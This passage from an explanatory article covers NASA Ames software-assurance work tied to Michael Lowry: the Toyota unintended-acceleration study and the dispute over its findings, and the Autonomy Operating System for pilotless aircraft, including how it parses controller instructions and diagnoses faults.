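The group was called Automated Software Engineering in the 1990s. NASA's *Intelligence Report* for 2004–2005 names Lowry as the contact for Reliable Software Systems, one of four research areas in a division of about 250 people, and for a newly funded project on automated testing, program synthesis and code verification. By about 2005 the area had been renamed Robust Software Engineering. Coughlan took over the leadership in 2009. Lowry probably gave it up between about 2005 and 2009, likely when he moved to the lunar program in 2008.

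NASA's undated page for the group lists 37 members, with Sandy Lozito as acting lead. It describes program synthesis, the work Lowry came to Ames to do, as "not currently active." Pressburger, who helped build Amphion, is still a member. The group now works mostly on checking software, and also develops flight software for small spacecraft.

Much of the checking concerns autonomous systems and machine learning. Brat reported in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* that the group had created or updated more than ten tools for this work. One, FRET, turns requirements written in restricted English into logic that other programs can check for contradictions. AdaStress uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to search simulations for the most likely path to a failure. SafeDNN analyzes neural networks to find properties that engineers can use in testing. Brat listed Boeing among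 the users of several tools, and General Electric has added AdaStress to its own testing software.

The group may no longer exist under that name. An earlier version of NASA's profile of Papasin, the acting division chief, listed Robust Software Engineering among four technical areas. A later version lists only three: Aerospace Computing Innovations, Autonomous Systems and Robotics, and Mission Critical Software. Judging by the names, the group's work probably now belongs to Mission Critical Software, and it is unclear whether Lozito still leads it.

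## How was this work applied to Toyota's software and to pilotless aircraft?

In 2010 Lowry joined a NASA team looking for faults in the electronics that control the throttle of Toyota cars. Five years later he began leading the automated pilot project, the Autonomy Operating System (AOS).

### The search for a fault in Toyota's software

The throttle is the valve that controls how much air enters a car's engine. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a computer and a motor. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up when they weren't pressing the pedal, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause.

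NASA's biography of Lowry calls him the software lead, but the team list in NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) gives nobody that title. It lists Michael Kirsch and Oscar Gonzalez as co-leads of the whole team, and Lowry as a core member, described as "Software Reliability, Scientist". Both accounts can be true, since the software work was only one part of the study. Other core members included Gerard Holzmann of JPL, who created the model checker SPIN, and Johann Schumann of Ames, who later worked on AOS.

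The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010. Engineers from Ames and JPL worked in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take the source code away. Because time was short, they concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry.

The engineers began with three static analysis tools, Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno. In a software appendix to the report, NASA explained that no single tool catches everything and that the warnings from different tools overlap remarkably little. The engineers then used SPIN on models of the code that reads the pedal and other sensors and drives the throttle motor. They found several potential problems, but all required unrealistic delays, and the engineers couldn't connect any to unintended acceleration. They also built simulations of the throttle software and compared the results with a test bench and real cars.

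A software error could explain the complaints only if something caused it, it opened the throttle, it left no error code, and it persisted even though the program refreshes most of its sensor and control data within 16 milliseconds. NASA found no such error in more than 280,000 lines of code. Its formal finding was only that the engineers, with the tools they used, had found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. NASA added that no reasonable amount of analysis could prove software this complex free of errors, so the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system."

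Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went much further when he announced the results in February 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said.

### The dispute over the findings

That May, Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011) published a long critique for the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration...*. They objected that the team had relied heavily on Toyota's engineers, had no specialists in engine management, and had concentrated too much on large throttle openings, since an engine can produce a lot of torque at smaller ones. Redactions in the published report made the work hard to check. The critics also doubted that NASA had tested all 280,000 lines, because some of the tests used a model of the code instead of the code itself. This last objection is only partly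 right, because the static analysis tools did examine the source code and the engineers checked their models against real cars.

More damaging evidence came out in October 2013, at an Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, had worked with Toyota's source code for about 18 months. In his trial slides, Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, argued that NASA had been working from wrong or missing information:

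- NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct corrupted data. Barr found that it had no such protection.
- Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41% of its stack, the memory that holds temporary data for unfinished routines. Barr calculated 94%, before allowing for routines that call themselves. A stack that overflows can overwrite other data.
- A second chip monitored the main processor, but NASA never received its source code.

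Barr's theory of the crash centered on one of the program's 24 tasks, which confidentiality rules required him to call "Task X". It converted the pedal position into a throttle command and also ran the fail-safes, so a single corrupted bit could disable both. In vehicle tests, if the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, the car could keep accelerating until the driver took their foot completely off the brake. Barr considered this the most likely explanation for the crash but conceded that he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty.

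Toyota blamed driver error. Its software expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, another expert for the plaintiffs, noted a year later that Toyota still denied any flaw in the system (Koopman 2014, *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*).

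Barr didn't persuade NHTSA either. In 2015 it turned down a Corolla owner's request for an investigation. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015), the agency said that neither its research center, nor Toyota, nor the computer's maker could identify the conditions that would cause a fault Barr had described, or reproduce the fault in a car. It also said that the Corolla's computer came from a different manufacturer and ran different software. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016) rejected another request, this one to make Toyota correct its throttle software.

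If a fault is very rare, failing to reproduce it is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Koopman roughly calculated that 430,000 Camrys, a year's production, would run for about 157 million hours a year if each were driven an hour a day. At 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours, they would have about 31 such faults a year, far too few for a tester with a handful of cars to expect one. The fail-safes would catch some of these, and the calculation doesn't show that any of them would open a throttle. Barr's evidence didn't establish what caused the crash, but I think it seriously weakened NASA's finding, which relied partly on memory protection that the car apparently didn't have.

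### The Autonomy Operating System

Large drones usually have a crew on the ground who fly them by remote control and talk to air traffic controllers. Lowry's team wanted onboard software to do both jobs, first for drones and eventually for air taxis. Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues (2017) named this set of programs "Pilot-in-a-Box" in *Autonomy Operating System for UAVs*.

*Design Considerations for a Variable Autonomy Executive for UAS in the NAS*, a paper from about 2018, describes the system more fully. "UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft systems, and the "NAS" is the national airspace. Lowry's coauthors included Anupa Bajwa, Adam Sweet, Charles Fry, Michael Dalal and Schumann at Ames; Thomas Pressburger, who had helped build Amphion; Deborah Dahl; and Gabor Karsai and Nagabhushan Mahadevan of Vanderbilt University.

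The team started from the fact that a pilot's freedom changes from minute to minute. A controller may dictate every heading, then tell the pilot to follow the plane ahead and turn when ready. Software that could only follow exact directions would add to the controllers' workload, which already limits traffic. Airspace near a busy airport can handle about twice as many flights when pilots keep apart by sight as when controllers separate them. AOS also had to understand speech. Controllers can send some instructions as text, but those working near airports told the team they expect a reply within three seconds.

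AOS runs on NASA's core Flight System, open-source software for small spacecraft. The system divides the work among apps, which might control temperature or point the spacecraft, and gives them a shared message channel. When one app publishes a battery reading, for example, every app subscribed to those readings receives it.

The team added a second channel, called the "knowledge bus," for programs that reason. It is a database of time-stamped logical assertions. When a controller gives an instruction, the language program stores the instruction's meaning there as an assertion. The navigation program reads the assertion and works out a new route in the same way whether the instruction arrived as speech or text.

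Most of the reasoning programs are general-purpose tools that work from models or rules that engineers write:

| Program | Job in AOS |
|---|---|
| GATE | Turns the words of an instruction into assertions |
| Prolog | Applies logical rules, for example to work out headings |
| Z3 | Finds solutions that satisfy a set of constraints |
| DR | Matches sensor readings to possible faults |
| R2U2 | Filters sensor data, estimates probabilities and checks the timing of events |
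| PLEXIL | Carries out plans and procedures |

### From a spoken instruction to a heading

Aircraft often approach a runway by flying part of a rectangle around it. One side, the downwind leg, is parallel to the runway and flown in the opposite direction to landing. A controller might tell an aircraft approaching runway 31, "Intercept the downwind on the right 45."

Speech recognition first turns this into text. GATE then labels the text in layers. It starts with parts of speech and basic concepts such as compass headings, then groups the words into phrases, picks out aviation terms such as "downwind", and assembles the complete instruction as an assertion.

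The navigation program's rules give runway 31 a heading of 310 degrees, since a runway's number is its compass heading divided by ten and rounded. The downwind leg runs in the opposite direction, so its heading is 130 degrees (310 + 180 − 360). For "right 45" the program subtracts 45 from 130 and gets a heading of 085. (The paper describes the 45 degrees as an offset from the runway heading, but the answer is 085 only if the offset is from the downwind heading.) The program then adds two legs to the route. The aircraft flies 085 until it meets the downwind line, then turns to 130 and follows it.

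Lowry and colleagues reported that GATE's rules still produced correct interpretations when speech recognition got 2% to 4% of the words wrong. A garbled "the" probably doesn't affect the interpretation, but a misheard number may produce a valid instruction with the wrong heading. AOS reads clearances back to the controller, as human pilots do, so the controller has a chance to catch such mistakes.

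AOS also stores what controllers have told it to expect. In one test, it was cleared to leave Palo Alto, climb to 3,000 feet and expect 5,000 feet ten minutes after departure. It then lost radio contact. Under the standard procedure for flying on instruments, an aircraft that loses contact treats the expected altitude as an order, so AOS determined that it should climb at the ten-minute mark. A typical drone that loses contact instead circles up to a preset altitude and then flies to a preset place, and controllers would have to clear a lot of traffic out of its way.

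### A stuck elevator

The most ambitious example involves a fault that doesn't have to be on any checklist. A small airplane is flying to an airport beyond some mountains when a sensor detects an unusually high electric current on the airplane's left side. The cause could be a faulty current sensor, a jammed left aileron (which helps roll the airplane), or a jammed left elevator (which helps raise or lower the nose).

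A program called Decision Maker identifies the fault by testing the controls, much as a pilot would. It commands gentle rolls to the right and left, and the airplane responds normally, which rules out the aileron. It then commands the nose up and down, but the airplane pitches at only 60% of the expected rate. A bad current sensor wouldn't slow the pitching, so the left elevator must be stuck.

Decision Maker next determines that the airplane can no longer climb steeply enough to cross the mountains safely. The high current is also draining the battery, which makes the longer route around them less viable. Decision Maker finds no feasible route to the original destination, so it plans to continue to a waypoint on the near side of the mountains and divert to another airport. PLEXIL carries out the new plan through the autopilot.

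Decision Maker takes its basic design from AutoBayes, a system for program synthesis, which was Lowry's earlier field. AutoBayes breaks a specification into parts and assembles code that meets it, and Decision Maker similarly breaks an emergency into parts and assembles a plan.

### Which parts flew?

The team simulated the stuck elevator in a laboratory, running the full flight software with the flight simulator X-Plane in place of the airplane. In a comparable flight test, an eight-rotor drone had to replan after the laser altimeter it used to follow the terrain failed. The team tested the loss of radio contact in the laboratory and on a drone, although the airspace around the drone was simulated.

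Drones also flew in response to spoken instructions from experimenters acting as the controller, with simulated aircraft as traffic. A computer on the ground converted the speech to text using the commercial program Dragon Professional and sent the text to the drone, whose own computer handled the remaining processing. This setup avoided one of the hardest parts of the problem, which is recognizing speech over real aviation radio that can be weak and noisy. Lowry and colleagues acknowledged that such conditions needed more work, and were developing a speech recognizer to run on board.

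They also acknowledged that AOS had "only a fraction of the knowledge needed by a pilot," and they expected to add more through new apps.

### From automation to autonomy

Lowry and colleagues distinguished automation, which does a task until something unusual happens, from autonomy, which also handles the unusual event. When automation reaches its limits, it "fails over to humans," as when an autopilot hands control back to the pilot. They argued that this works poorly for drones because a crew on the ground often doesn't know enough about the aircraft's situation to catch the failure in time. Research on automation had mostly tried to give pilots better information about faults. The AOS team wanted the aircraft to diagnose the fault, choose a response and carry it out by itself.

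I find this persuasive as a criticism of remote crews, but without a crew, the software's mistakes are more dangerous because nobody can take over. Carrying a second copy of AOS wouldn't help with design errors, for the reasons Lowry gave in 2002. The team tested representative scenarios and reported no failure rates, so the tests show that the approach is feasible but not how often it would fail.

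A regulator would need evidence about several other things. AOS diagnoses faults using engineers' models of the aircraft, so it could misdiagnose a fault that the models leave out, much as Amphion could write a wrong program from a wrong axiom. Z3 was a "soft real-time" component, meaning it could sometimes miss a deadline, and someone would have to show that the aircraft stayed safe when it did. The core Flight System had a good record on spacecraft, but that was little evidence about the reasoning programs the team had added. The evidence for PLEXIL was stronger because the language has a precise mathematical definition with proven properties. This helps to show that AOS will carry out a plan correctly, though the plan itself could still be bad.

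Dalal (2019), in *Overview of the PLEXIL Plan Execution Technology and its Applications in Autonomous...*, described AOS as a feasibility study. As of October 2019, the team was still studying several questions, including whether AOS could provide "verifiable, certifiable" flight software. Dalal listed possible next steps, including releasing AOS as open-source software, working with private companies and trying it on other aircraft. That December, Lowry, Bajwa and Schumann (2019), in *Autonomous Operating System (AOS)*, still described the system in the present tense. It is unclear whether any of these steps followed or whether work on AOS continues in 2026.

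Lowry published his case for autonomous flight before today's large language models existed. AOS used machine learning mainly to recognize speech and made its flying decisions with explicit rules and models that engineers could inspect. The AOS papers don't show whether Lowry would trust a language model with those decisions or how much human oversight he would want if one made them.
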